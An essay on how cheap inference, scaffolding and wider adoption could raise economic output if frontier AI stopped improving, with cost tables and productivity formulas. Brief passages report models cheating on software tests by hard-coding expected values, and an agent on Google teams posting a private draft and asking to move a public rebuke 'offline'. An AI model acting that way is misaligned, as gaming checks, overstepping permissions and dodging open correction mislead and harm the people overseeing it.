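A company that buys new Nvidia chips in 2026 pays about 17.4 cents per petabyte over the life of the hardware. By 2029, if memory prices return to normal, a new buyer would pay about 7.2 cents. The owner of older chips that have already paid for themselves needs to cover only power and operations, which cost about 5.4 cents in 2026 and 2.2 cents in 2029. Both costs fall by a factor of about 1.35 a year, which is close to the long-run trend in chip prices even though 2026 is the peak of a shortage. If the shortage lasted until 2030, costs for new buyers would fall more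 slowly.

On the same figures, buying the hardware accounts for about 86% of the cost of a new chip's work. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* similarly puts the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. A wave of bankruptcies could therefore make inference suddenly cheap, because new owners could buy the equipment for much less than it originally cost.

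Inference hardware may also be improving faster than the arithmetic figures imply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that capacity for running agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for computing power. These figures measure total capacity rather than capacity per dollar, but they suggest that designers are adapting their chips to the work customers now want. If chip sales stay high enough to pay for research, a reasonable central guess seems to be that the cost of computation will fall by a factor of 1.4 each year.

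### A $100 task in 2040

Take a task that costs $100 in inference at the end of 2026 and ask what the same result would cost 14 years later.

| Yearly fall in price | Total fall | Price at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 7%, like the posted prices of existing models in 2025–26 | 2.7-fold | $38 |
| 1.4 times | 111-fold | 90 cents |
| 4 times for three years, then 1.4 times | 2,600-fold | 4 cents |
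| 4 times for all 14 years | 268 million-fold | 0.00004 cents |

The 90-cent path assumes that only hardware improves. It fits a ban on training, under which nobody may build a smaller model that does the same job. The 4-cent path adds three years of gains from distillation, shorter reasoning and competition, and fits a technical ceiling better. A price of $38 would require sellers to keep nearly all the savings from better hardware, which is hard to imagine in a market with several similar models. The gap between the top models is already shrinking and competition is shifting towards cost and reliability, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

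The last row is not credible. If hardware provides a factor of 1.4 a year, other improvements have to provide about 2.9 a year to reach the total of 4, and over 14 years that compounds to 2.4 million. A model that uses 40 billion parameters for each token would have to give the same answers with about 17,000. Even if it needed only a hundredth of the tokens to finish the task, it could use only 1.7 million parameters for each one, far too few to store a frontier model's knowledge.

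Electricity leads to the same conclusion. On Matsuoka's figures, power is about 5% of the full cost of running a new chip, so $100 of computation at cost uses about 66 kilowatt-hours. The price in the last row would pay for 17 joules, which a 10-watt bulb uses in under two seconds, so energy per task would have to fall about 14 million-fold. Physics allows this, since *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that present hardware is at least $10^{19}$ times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. But Nvidia's Rubin generation, the newest that Matsuoka considers, moves only about 2.2 times as much data per watt as the H100, which came two generations earlier.

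The price data also show a slowdown. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found that it fell only 1.7-fold a year for the weakest group of models on the science test. Many of the cost-cutting methods also have natural limits. Engineers who have gone from 16 bits per parameter to 4 can gain at most another factor of four by going to 1. Matsuoka notes that compression of the model's working memory is already close to its theoretical limit.

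Prices could fall faster in the first few years than in the 4-cent path. If the decline slowed evenly between Roodman and Bye's two rates, a newly reached level of performance would become about 350 times cheaper in two years, compared with 16 times in the 4-cent path. However, those declines happened while better models kept coming out and the older models' best customers switched to them. Without newer competitors, the last frontier models might stay expensive for longer.

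If frontier AI stops improving later, prices have less time to fall by 2040. On the same two paths, a task that costs $100 at the end of 2030 would cost $3.46 or 15 cents by the end of 2040.

For much work, the difference between 90 cents and 4 cents won't matter, because nearly all the remaining cost will be human time. If a person who earns $40 an hour spends half an hour checking the result, the total cost of the task falls from $120 to $20.90 with inference at 90 cents, or to $20.04 with inference at 4 cents. The lower price matters for work that nobody checks, or that a firm wants done a million times.

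### How much inference there could be

Even if each task costs little to run, there may not be enough inference for everyone who wants it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI, and demand still exceeds supply. While that lasts, buyers bid against each other and the price can stay well above cost.

If frontier AI stopped improving, developers could immediately use training capacity to serve customers. Inference used an estimated 60–70% of AI's electricity in 2024, and *Photons = Tokens* cites a projection of about two thirds for 2026. If developers moved all their training capacity to inference, the amount of inference would rise by about half, a one-off gain equal to a few months of growth at the recent rate.

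Electricity constraints will take longer to ease. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that the world's data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, about twice as much as in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. The agency's World Energy Outlook lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as the main limits. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what local grids can support, and companies will not build all of them.

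Inference can grow faster than its electricity supply because newer chips do more computation per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025) projected that installed computing capacity would grow 2.3 times a year and AI's electricity use 1.6 times, which implies about 1.4 times as much computation per unit of electricity each year. If data centres never used more power than in 2030, but efficiency kept improving at that rate as owners replaced old chips, capacity would still grow 29-fold by 2040. With a more cautious efficiency gain of 1.2 times a year, it would grow sixfold.

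In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's compute could support about 7 million digital workers, meaning AI agents that could together do as much as 7 million people on tasks the agents are able to do. That was a tiny number compared with the world's workforce, but a year later Epoch concluded that the compute buildout could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If OpenAI's capacity grew from the 2025 figure by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it could support about 3 billion digital workers by late 2040. This estimate doesn't account for whether there would be useful work for them, but it makes a general shortage of inference in 2040 unlikely.

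Demand could still keep pace with supply, depending on how strongly it responds to price (its elasticity, $\varepsilon$). If the quantity people buy is proportional to $P^{-\varepsilon}$, where $P$ is the price, their spending is proportional to $P^{1-\varepsilon}$. With an elasticity of 1.5, a 111-fold fall in price would lead people to buy about 1,200 times as much and spend ten times as much. AI would then need far more chips and power than in 2026, and shortages could hold the price up for years. With an elasticity of 0.5, people would buy ten times as much but spend a tenth of what they did, and there would soon be too many data centres.

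The evidence on which case applies is mixed. Google processed about 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, a 330-fold increase. Matsuoka argues that such totals exaggerate demand because they include unrequested summaries, subsidised use, and agents rereading the same text. Matsuoka estimates that underlying demand was doubling or tripling each year. Some companies have since begun to ration their use. Roytburg reports that the 1% of firms on Ramp that spend most on AI cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August 2026, even as prices fell. A few months of cuts do not establish how demand will respond to lower prices in the long run, and it is not yet clear how much AI will be used by firms that have barely begun to adopt it.

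### Cheap inference and access in poor countries

To use AI, a person needs a device, electricity, a connection, a way to pay and a model that works well in a language they understand. Cheaper inference does not meet any of these needs. A farmer without a phone signal in 2040 could not use a model whether a task cost 4 cents or $100.

For people with internet access, whether inference is affordable depends on the task. At the end of 2026, a 1,000-word answer from Claude Fable 5.2 costs about 5 cents, not counting reasoning. Even if only hardware improves, that falls to about a twentieth of a cent by 2040, so advice on a crop disease or a school exercise would be nearly free almost anywhere. Long tasks could still be expensive for poor people. For someone who lives on $3 a day, a long task would take almost a third of the day's budget at 90 cents, but only about 1% at 4 cents. The gap between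 the two paths would be large for a village clinic, even though it would be trivial for a London law firm.

Governments might also want models running inside their own borders. That can be expensive, because an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one. Matsuoka cites a study in which the cost of a million tokens on identical hardware ranged from 21 cents to $15.25, depending on how fully the operator used the hardware. A small country running its own data centre at low load could pay many times the world price. Buying from abroad is cheaper but leaves the country dependent on foreign companies and governments. In June 2026 a US government directive led to the suspension of a new frontier model days after its launch.

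Open-weight models reduce that dependence. According to Epoch AI, they were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity in October 2026. If progress stopped because of a technical limit, open-weight developers would have years to catch up, and by 2040 every country could probably have its own copy of a model close to the best. A ban on training would instead make the gap permanent, so poor countries could run the second-best models freely but would need a seller's permission to use the best.

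### Cognitive industrialization

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, base a broader argument on these trends. Their main subject is how AI might go from human-level ability to superintelligence, but they also describe what happens if it does not. They expect the work that existing models can do to become a commodity, with standard quality and interchangeable suppliers, much as goods once made by hand did when factories began producing them. They call this cognitive industrialization, and they think some degree of it is highly plausible even for someone who is pessimistic about further breakthroughs.

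Genewein and colleagues start from three trends of the past decade. Each year, computation per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, investment in hardware 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. To satisfy a sceptic, they leave out the growth in investment. Multiplying the other two gives 4.5, which they round down to 4. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. They ask the reader to imagine that almost anyone could spend a few dollars on AI runs like those that solved the Navier–Stokes problem or translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks.

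The weak step is assuming that prices keep falling by a factor of 4 a year for ten years. If the decline slows to a factor of 1.4 a year after three years, the billion-dollar workload would still cost $1.5 million after ten years and about $390,000 at the end of 2040. With hardware gains alone, it would cost $9 million in 2040. Governments and big companies would still be the ones running the largest projects.

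Genewein and colleagues allow that they could be wrong by some orders of magnitude, and for smaller jobs their conclusion still holds after the correction. Five dollars in 2040 would buy what costs $13,000 in 2026 on the 4-cent path and about $560 on the 90-cent path. That would cover much of the desk work people now pay professionals to do, as long as a 2026 model can do it well. In September 2026, Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, already saw tokens beginning to sell more like a commodity. Buyers still paid a premium for the best models, though. In May, Anthropic earned about 42% of the revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, from about 11% of the tokens.

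Genewein and colleagues also give reasons why cheap inference might not make work cheap. Many tasks may still need people, who would become the bottleneck. Developers might use much of the new capacity for research instead of serving customers, although a lasting stop in AI progress would give them less reason to. In contests such as cyber-defence, lower prices let both attackers and defenders buy more inference, so defenders may have to spend as much as before to keep up.

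## What a model that no longer improves can still be made to do

Cheap inference lets people buy more work from the same model, but not necessarily better work. To get better results without changing the model's parameters, people have to change how many times it tries, what software it runs in, what examples it sees, or how they organise the job. Most of these changes help only where somebody can easily tell a good result from a bad one.

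### Many attempts and a checker

A model's output is partly random, so a second attempt at a task may succeed where the first failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If a model has a 20% success rate, ten independent attempts have a $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%, chance of including at least one correct answer. As the price per attempt falls, more users can afford to make ten attempts, but they still have to pick out a correct answer. A user who can't recognise one and picks at random is still right only 20% of the time.

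We can now add a checker, such as a program that tests each attempt and delivers the first one that passes. If it passes every correct answer but also some wrong ones, the user receives the following after up to ten attempts.

| Share of wrong answers that pass | Correct result | Wrong result | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| 1% | 87% | 3% | 10% |
| 5% | 78% | 16% | 6% |
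| 20% | 55% | 44% | 1% |
| All | 20% | 80% | 0% |

More attempts don't make up for a bad checker. If the checker passes one in five wrong answers, about 44% of the answers it passes will be wrong, however many attempts the model makes.

Mathematics has an excellent checker in Lean, and software has tests. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas was asked what was holding AI agents back. He said that models are good at tasks with a good feedback loop and struggle at those without one. He also warned that models can cheat on software tests, for instance by working out which values a test expects and writing those into the program. In that case, extra attempts produce more programs that cheat as well as more that work.

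Attempts by one model are also less independent than the formula assumes. If a model averages 20% because it always solves one task in five and never solves the others, ten attempts still solve only 20%. Most real tasks probably fall between that case and full independence. Patel mentioned research from Tsinghua University in which a model without reasoning training, given enough tries, could answer questions as well as a model with it. Douglas doubted that the result holds for frontier models, because he thought the research had used comparatively little compute for reasoning training.

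Repeated attempts help a lot when checks are reliable and the attempts are independent. On METR's success curve with $\beta = 1$, ten checked attempts succeed half the time on tasks about 14 times as long as those on which a single attempt succeeds half the time. A horizon of one working week would become 14 weeks. This is an upper limit, since copies of one model repeat many of the same mistakes.

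Without a checker, developers can have the model answer several times and take the most common answer. This corrects occasional errors but makes errors the model usually makes even more likely. On a question with two possible answers, if the model is right 70% of the time, a majority of five answers will be right 84% of the time. If it is right only 30% of the time, the majority will be right 16% of the time.

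For much office work, the only checker is a person. Suppose a job takes $T$ hours by hand and checking the model's attempt takes $c$ hours. If the attempt fails, the person does the job anyway, so the average time is $c + (1-p)T$. That is less than $T$ only if

$$c < pT$$

At a 20% success rate, a five-hour job is worth giving to the model only if checking takes less than an hour. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes Christian Catalini's argument that AI has made generating things much cheaper, but not verifying them. In Catalini's view, whether work could be automated used to depend on whether it was routine, and now increasingly depends on whether it can be measured. Fowler, a software engineer, adds that measurements can mislead, since the number of lines a programmer writes is a poor guide to productivity.

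### Scaffolding, teams of agents and longer reasoning

Checks are most valuable inside a long job. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. If scaffolding checks every step and has the model repeat a failed step once, the success rate rises to 99.96% per step and 98% for the whole job, with no change to the model. The method fails where a step has no reliable check, or where the model misunderstood the job at the start and, for example, wrote a program that passes all its tests but doesn't do what was asked.

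Ethan Mollick, who studies innovation at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote in his June 2026 essay *The Twilight of the Chatbots* that a good "harness", or scaffolding, improves on what the model can do by itself. He cited a test by Epoch AI in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks, using $251 in tokens. A single success doesn't show how often the model would succeed, but it shows how far a model can get with tools and enough time.

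Users are still finding better ways to set up models already on sale. Mimsical's *AI Is an Assistant, Not a Replacement* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* column that describes how users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, including an Australian goatherd, found a way to get finished programs without human intervention.

Scaffolding can also run many copies of a model at once. Mollick (2026), in *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)*, used one "orchestrator" agent that started other agents as needed, gave them instructions and reported back. In minutes they did the research, graphs and layouts for an article, which would have taken Mollick hours, and they made many versions to choose from. This suits work that divides into separate pieces. If a share $s$ of a job can be split among $N$ agents and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of

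$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/N}$$

which engineers call Amdahl's law. If 90% of a job divides, 100 agents finish it about nine times as fast as one, and no number of agents can make it more than ten times as fast. Extra copies also bring no new knowledge. Members of a human team catch one another's errors partly because they have had different training, whereas copies of one model tend to have the same blind spots.

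A model can instead spend longer on a single attempt, trying an approach and starting again if it reaches a contradiction. Sometimes a prompt is enough to make it do this. The journalist Kelsey Piper wrote a long prompt for working out where a photograph was taken, in which she encourages the model to consider five hypotheses and give each a probability. Bricken told Patel that the model would probably do worse without the prompt, but he had not run the comparison.

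Longer reasoning can solve hard mathematical problems, but it has limits. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reports that OpenAI's model took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. He also quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Nor can a model use extra reasoning time to discover facts it has never learned, such as what a particular customer dislikes.

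### Fine-tuning and redesigned work

A firm can supply some of those facts by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on the firm's own examples. This works best when the firm has many past cases with known outcomes, such as insurance claims or customer complaints. It works badly when there are few examples or the task keeps changing.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher replied that developers could easily train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, because the training would fit the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and the biologist's next small task would need its own. He argued that people are valuable because they pick up such skills without separate training for each.

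A stop in progress would make fine-tuning more worthwhile. Suppose that adapting a model to one task costs $50,000 and saves $1,000 a week. If a better general model replaces it after six months, the firm has saved only $26,000 and made a loss. If nothing replaces it for five years, the firm has saved $260,000. Firms might therefore specialise models by country, industry and department once they no longer expected better ones soon. If a strict ban on training caused the stop, it could also forbid fine-tuning, though this would be hard to enforce on open-weight models.

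Firms can also change the job to suit the model. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that programming agents get by without learning on the job because they read the existing code at the start of a session and pick up what a new employee might need six months to learn. Patel replied that code serves as an external memory that few other jobs have.

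With fourteen years and an unchanging model, though, firms could build such a memory for other jobs. They could record the reasons for decisions, keep each customer's history in one place and write down rules that staff now learn by watching. But these records would capture only knowledge that people can put into words. Patel compares passing on the rest to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. Each student makes one attempt and leaves, the teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student has to play from the notes.

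Redesigning work takes more than better records. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that executives at firms that have aggressively adopted AI repeatedly describe a few teams of two or three people becoming 10 to 100 times as productive in a year, which has led to infighting and confusion instead of a company-wide boom. These figures are anecdotes, and people misjudge such gains. Patel cited an experiment in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI while their measured output fell by about 20%. Even so, Mollick plausibly attributes the lack of a company-wide boom to AI being designed for one person at a time, which leaves a company of 10,000 people with 10,000 private accounts.

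Google researchers tried the alternative, which Mollick also describes. They placed an AI agent on more than 20 real teams for five months, with its own account and the freedom to act without being asked. It got a lot of work done, but it also posted a link to an unfinished draft that the owner had wanted to keep private, and it bothered senior people with minor problems. When an engineering lead told it in front of the team to stop talking, it sent a private message asking to take such feedback "offline". Scaffolding could prevent some of these blunders with simple rules about whom to contact, but a general sense of what colleagues would mind is harder to write down.

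### The dispute between Bricken and Patel

Near the end of the 2025 interview, Bricken predicted that even if AI progress stopped completely, "we should expect to see [white-collar tasks] automated within the next five years", because the work is so valuable and data about it is so easy to collect. He thought automation would be worthwhile even if developers had to teach the model every task separately. Douglas agreed that existing algorithms would be enough, given the right data, and that the cost would be trivial compared with the salaries.

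Bricken and Douglas imagined that algorithms would stop improving but training would continue. Developers would still record people at work and train models on the recordings, so the models would keep getting better at those jobs. That could happen if progress had stopped at a technical ceiling. A ban on training would prevent it, and few companies could pay for it after a collapse in funding.

Patel (2025) predicted in June that if AI progress stopped then, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays for his podcast, and rated them five out of ten. A model can improve during a session as it is corrected, but unlike a human editor, it loses what it learned when the session ends. Patel thought more training data would not fix this, so models would be able to do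 many parts of a job but not the whole job.

The two predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Bricken was talking about tasks, while Patel accepted that AI would automate many tasks and was talking about employment. Losing even a fifth of white-collar jobs, which is within Patel's limit, would be an enormous change.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel's post, also doubted that models would automate office work on a massive scale without further progress, but he thought other weaknesses mattered more. In programming, models could not yet match a person given three hours, usually because they were confused or managed the work badly, not because they lacked experience. For the podcast tasks, he thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but no company offered an easy way to do this. He argued that models are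 worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples to learn from, and that both are differences of degree.

Kokotajlo also replied, describing a crude substitute for learning on the job. Developers could fine-tune a model every week, and later every day, on records of its recent work. They could still do this if research had reached its limit.

In December 2025 Patel argued that companies weren't using AI widely because it lacked abilities they need. He dismissed other people's explanation, that any technology takes time to spread, as "cope". Companies hire people all the time, he argued, and an AI as capable as a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, since it could read a company's messages in minutes and the company could copy a model it already trusted.

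When Patel put this to him, Amodei replied that delays are real even when the product works. A developer at a large company can install Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, but large companies adopt it months later because lawyers have to approve it, security staff have to review it, and executives have to justify the budget. This is good evidence that diffusion takes time, but delays of months, or even several years, would be over well before 2040. If Amodei is right, fixed models would eventually deliver most of what they are capable of, but they would not gain the abilities they lack.

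In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) is more optimistic than Patel about the models of September 2026. He considers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 "already enough for transformative impact in large sections of the economy". He argues that people barely use the models' abilities and often don't know about them. He himself did not know that GPT-6 Astra could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it did so to make a trailer for his book. He also had it turn *Zork*, a text-only game from 1977, into a 3D adventure, which he thinks would have taken people weeks.

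Such surprises are good evidence that a capability overhang exists, but not of how much it is worth to the economy. Mollick chose projects that interested him, and he says he knew enough about each subject to see where the AI went wrong. His June essay cites a study of Claude Code users in which people from other professions succeeded at coding tasks about as often as software engineers. Knowing the subject the program was about did make a difference. If that holds generally, people using the same cheap model will get different results depending on how well they know their subject.

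By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030, but he had not changed his mind about models that can't learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he says of GPT-6 that "it can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor".

### Tests on real work in late 2026

Patel made his 25% estimate when the longest time horizons were around two hours. In November 2026 they were about a working week. AI agents also got much better at paid work over the same period. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic published scores of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

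Patel's estimate can't simply be applied to a model that does so much better. But the rise isn't evidence of a large overhang either, because it is a rise between different models. To measure the overhang, somebody would have to rerun the October 2025 models with scaffolding from late 2026.

The best agent still gives clients a substandard result on about 59% of projects. By the inequality above, trying the agent first saves time if checking its work takes less than about 41% of the time needed to do the project by hand. Many clients can judge a logo or a chart much faster than that. Freelance projects also suit current models because an outsider can do them from a written brief. They require less of the knowledge that builds up inside a firm, which Patel thinks models lack.

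Computer use has improved too. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The newer model still falls well short of what unsupervised bookkeeping would require.

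Epoch AI's trial comes closer to ordinary employment. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch graded the results by the same standards as human work. In October the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

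In the November trial that Hong reported, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. When work scores 82%, a colleague still has to find the faulty parts before anyone can rely on the rest, so the score isn't the share of the job that is finished.

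Some of the faults look repairable. In research tasks the models relied on their first attempts, and scaffolding can make them produce several. More attempts may not fix their reuse of existing ideas or their trouble picking out the key findings. The most troublesome fault was that they preferred their own output to better human work, so a firm could not safely replace the human reviewer with another copy of the model. However, Epoch is a small research organisation, and its results may not apply well to jobs such as processing invoices, where right and wrong are clearer.

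Even on simple questions, models' scores overstate how dependable they are. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from ones that at least one model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of each question, they averaged 86%, which means each model failed at least once on about 76 questions on average.

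Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst, which a firm needs to know before leaving the model unsupervised. Voting or longer reasoning would fix some of the errors, but visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text. If a model stopped improving while its visual perception was still poor, it could handle contracts and spreadsheets, while people continued to check drawings and scans.

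On this evidence, a model frozen in December 2026 would probably not automate most office jobs, even with much better scaffolding. It could take over a large share of well-specified tasks whose results are easy to check, and that share would grow as firms redesigned their work. Patel's explanation has held up better than his number, which he gave for much weaker models.

If developers stopped training new models at a later date, AI could still keep improving, because the last models might by then be able to learn on the job. In 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would do this as well as a person by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Copies in different jobs could pool what they learned. Patel thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite rapidly without better algorithms, though Greenblatt cautioned that it could take longer if learning from each example needed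 a lot of compute.

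## How fast wider use raises economic output

By 2040, a frontier model that had stopped improving could still take over many well-specified tasks at very little cost. How much richer this would make a country depends on how much it spends on those tasks, how many of them firms hand over to AI, and how much firms save on each one. Economists combine these numbers with a simple formula, which usually gives a smaller gain than heavy AI users expect.

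### From savings on tasks to national output

The formula comes from Hulten's theorem, named after the economist Charles Hulten, who published it in 1978. Suppose that task $i$ accounts for a share $s_i$ of all costs in the economy, that firms use AI for a fraction $d_i$ of it, and that AI cuts the cost by a proportion $a_i$ wherever they use it. Then

$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \sum_i s_i\, d_i\, a_i$$

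Productivity here means total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined.

For example, suppose AI can help with work that makes up 40% of costs, firms use it for half of that work, and it cuts the cost of the work it is used for by 40%. The same people and machines would then produce about 8% more (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4). Spread over the 14 years to 2040, that would add about 0.55 percentage points to annual growth. If firms adopted AI in five years instead, annual growth would be about 1.5 points higher for those five years and no higher afterwards.

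Either way, the economy ends up 8% larger than it would have been, and then the extra growth stops. When models improve every year, they can do more kinds of work and save more on each. With frozen models, better scaffolding can still increase both for a while, but most of the extra growth has to come from adoption, which can't exceed 100%.

When people check AI's work, their time makes up most of the remaining cost, so cheaper inference adds little to the saving on each task. If a task costs $100 by hand and $60 with AI, including $10 for inference, free inference would raise the saving from 40% to 50%, and the national gain in the example from 8% to 10%. Cheaper inference could add more by making AI worth using on more tasks.

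The formula also implies smaller gains in poor countries, where desk work is a smaller part of the economy. If AI could help with only 10% of costs, the gain in the example would be 2% instead of 8%.

Output can rise by more than productivity, because higher productivity makes new buildings and equipment more profitable, so firms add more of them. In standard growth models, the eventual increase in output is roughly the productivity gain divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 60%, the 8% productivity gain raises output by about 13%, or 0.9% a year over 14 years.

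### Weak links

Hulten's formula is accurate for small savings but becomes unreliable when a task gets very cheap, because people don't want unlimited amounts of one thing. A builder who gets free architectural drawings still needs bricks, land and bricklayers for every house.

The extreme case is an economy that must combine its tasks in fixed proportions. If a task takes a share $s$ of costs and AI makes it free, the resources it used can go to all the other tasks, and output rises by a factor of

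$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

If a task accounts for 10% of costs, eliminating its cost multiplies output by 1/0.9, an increase of about 11%. After that, further improvement in the same task adds nothing, and the remaining tasks limit output.

Real economies are more flexible than this. When one service gets cheaper, people buy somewhat more of it and less of other things. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when people buy everything in fixed proportions. At an elasticity of 0.5, a common assumption in models of AI, output rises by about 23% if services that make up 10% of costs become free.

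Because of weak links, output also depends more on how many tasks AI can do than on how well it does each one. If tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, halving the cost of work that makes up 20% of the economy raises output by 11%, as much as making half of that work free. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International Monetary Fund note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), draws on a workshop of economists and AI researchers and likewise concludes that the share of tasks automated probably matters more for growth than the gains within each task.

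Cheap copies and repeated attempts make a frozen model better at work it can already do, but they do little for work that is physical or must be done in person. Anthropic gives the example of a home inspector who can write reports faster with AI but still has to drive to every house. As report-writing takes less time, driving and inspecting fill a larger share of the working day, and further speedups in report-writing save less and less time.

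### Why the gains arrive late

Technologies that change most of an economy have usually taken decades to raise its output. The economic historian Paul David described the classic case, electrification, in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Power stations opened in New York and London in the early 1880s, but at the end of the century electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took another two decades to reach about half.

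At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. This saved some fuel, but the large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange machines in the order the work required and build factories on one floor. That required new buildings and new ways of working, and few owners would scrap a working factory. American manufacturing productivity surged only in the 1920s.

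Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by roughly 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to 1995, then by nearly 3% a year for about a decade, before slowing again.

Part of the delay comes from how statisticians measure output. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them from serving customers to reorganising the work around a new technology. Its measured output falls by about 10%, because statisticians don't count the reorganisation as output. When the new way of working raises output to 15% above its original level, the statistics show a jump in productivity but not the earlier investment that produced it. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, is named after this dip and rise. After correcting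 for unmeasured investment linked to computers and software, it estimates that American productivity in 2017 was about 16% above the official level.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people will adopt AI only as fast as people and institutions change, however quickly researchers improve it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant. They argue that improving AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products each have their own speed limit, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades.

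Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest where mistakes are dangerous. They describe how the health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that turned out to miss two thirds of cases. Hospitals that have seen such failures have good reason to test the next product slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

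Price is not the main obstacle to adoption, at least in rich countries. Barhoumi and colleagues note that compliance costs, organisational inertia and lack of trust held back adoption even as inference prices fell steeply. But AI has advantages that electricity lacked. Firms already own the computers, and a software update can reach every office on the same day. If AI stopped improving, firms would also have no better model to wait for. Fourteen years is therefore probably long enough for most offices to adopt the frozen models, but not for hospitals, courts and schools to finish reorganising around them.

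### Estimates for models that stay as they are

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from research suggesting that AI could affect about 20% of American work, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of that work within ten years, or 4.6% of all work. He estimated from early experiments with chatbots that AI would cut the cost of each automated task by about 14%. Multiplying the share of work automated by the cost saving gives a total productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade.

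Acemoglu's estimate is based on the models of 2023, which could not work alone for an hour. If AI became so cheap that firms used it for all of the exposed work instead of 23%, the same calculation would give a gain of 2.9%, more than four times his estimate, without any improvement in the models.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a much higher estimate, also for models that never improve. Its researchers sampled 100,000 conversations and had Claude judge how long each task would have taken a professional without AI. The average was about 90 minutes, and Claude judged that AI had cut the time by about 80%. The researchers then weighted each task by its share of American wages and assumed no time savings on tasks that did not appear in the conversations. They estimated that if everyone adopted current models for these tasks within ten years, labour productivity (output per hour) would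 grow 1.8 percentage points faster each year, roughly doubling the growth rate seen since 2019.

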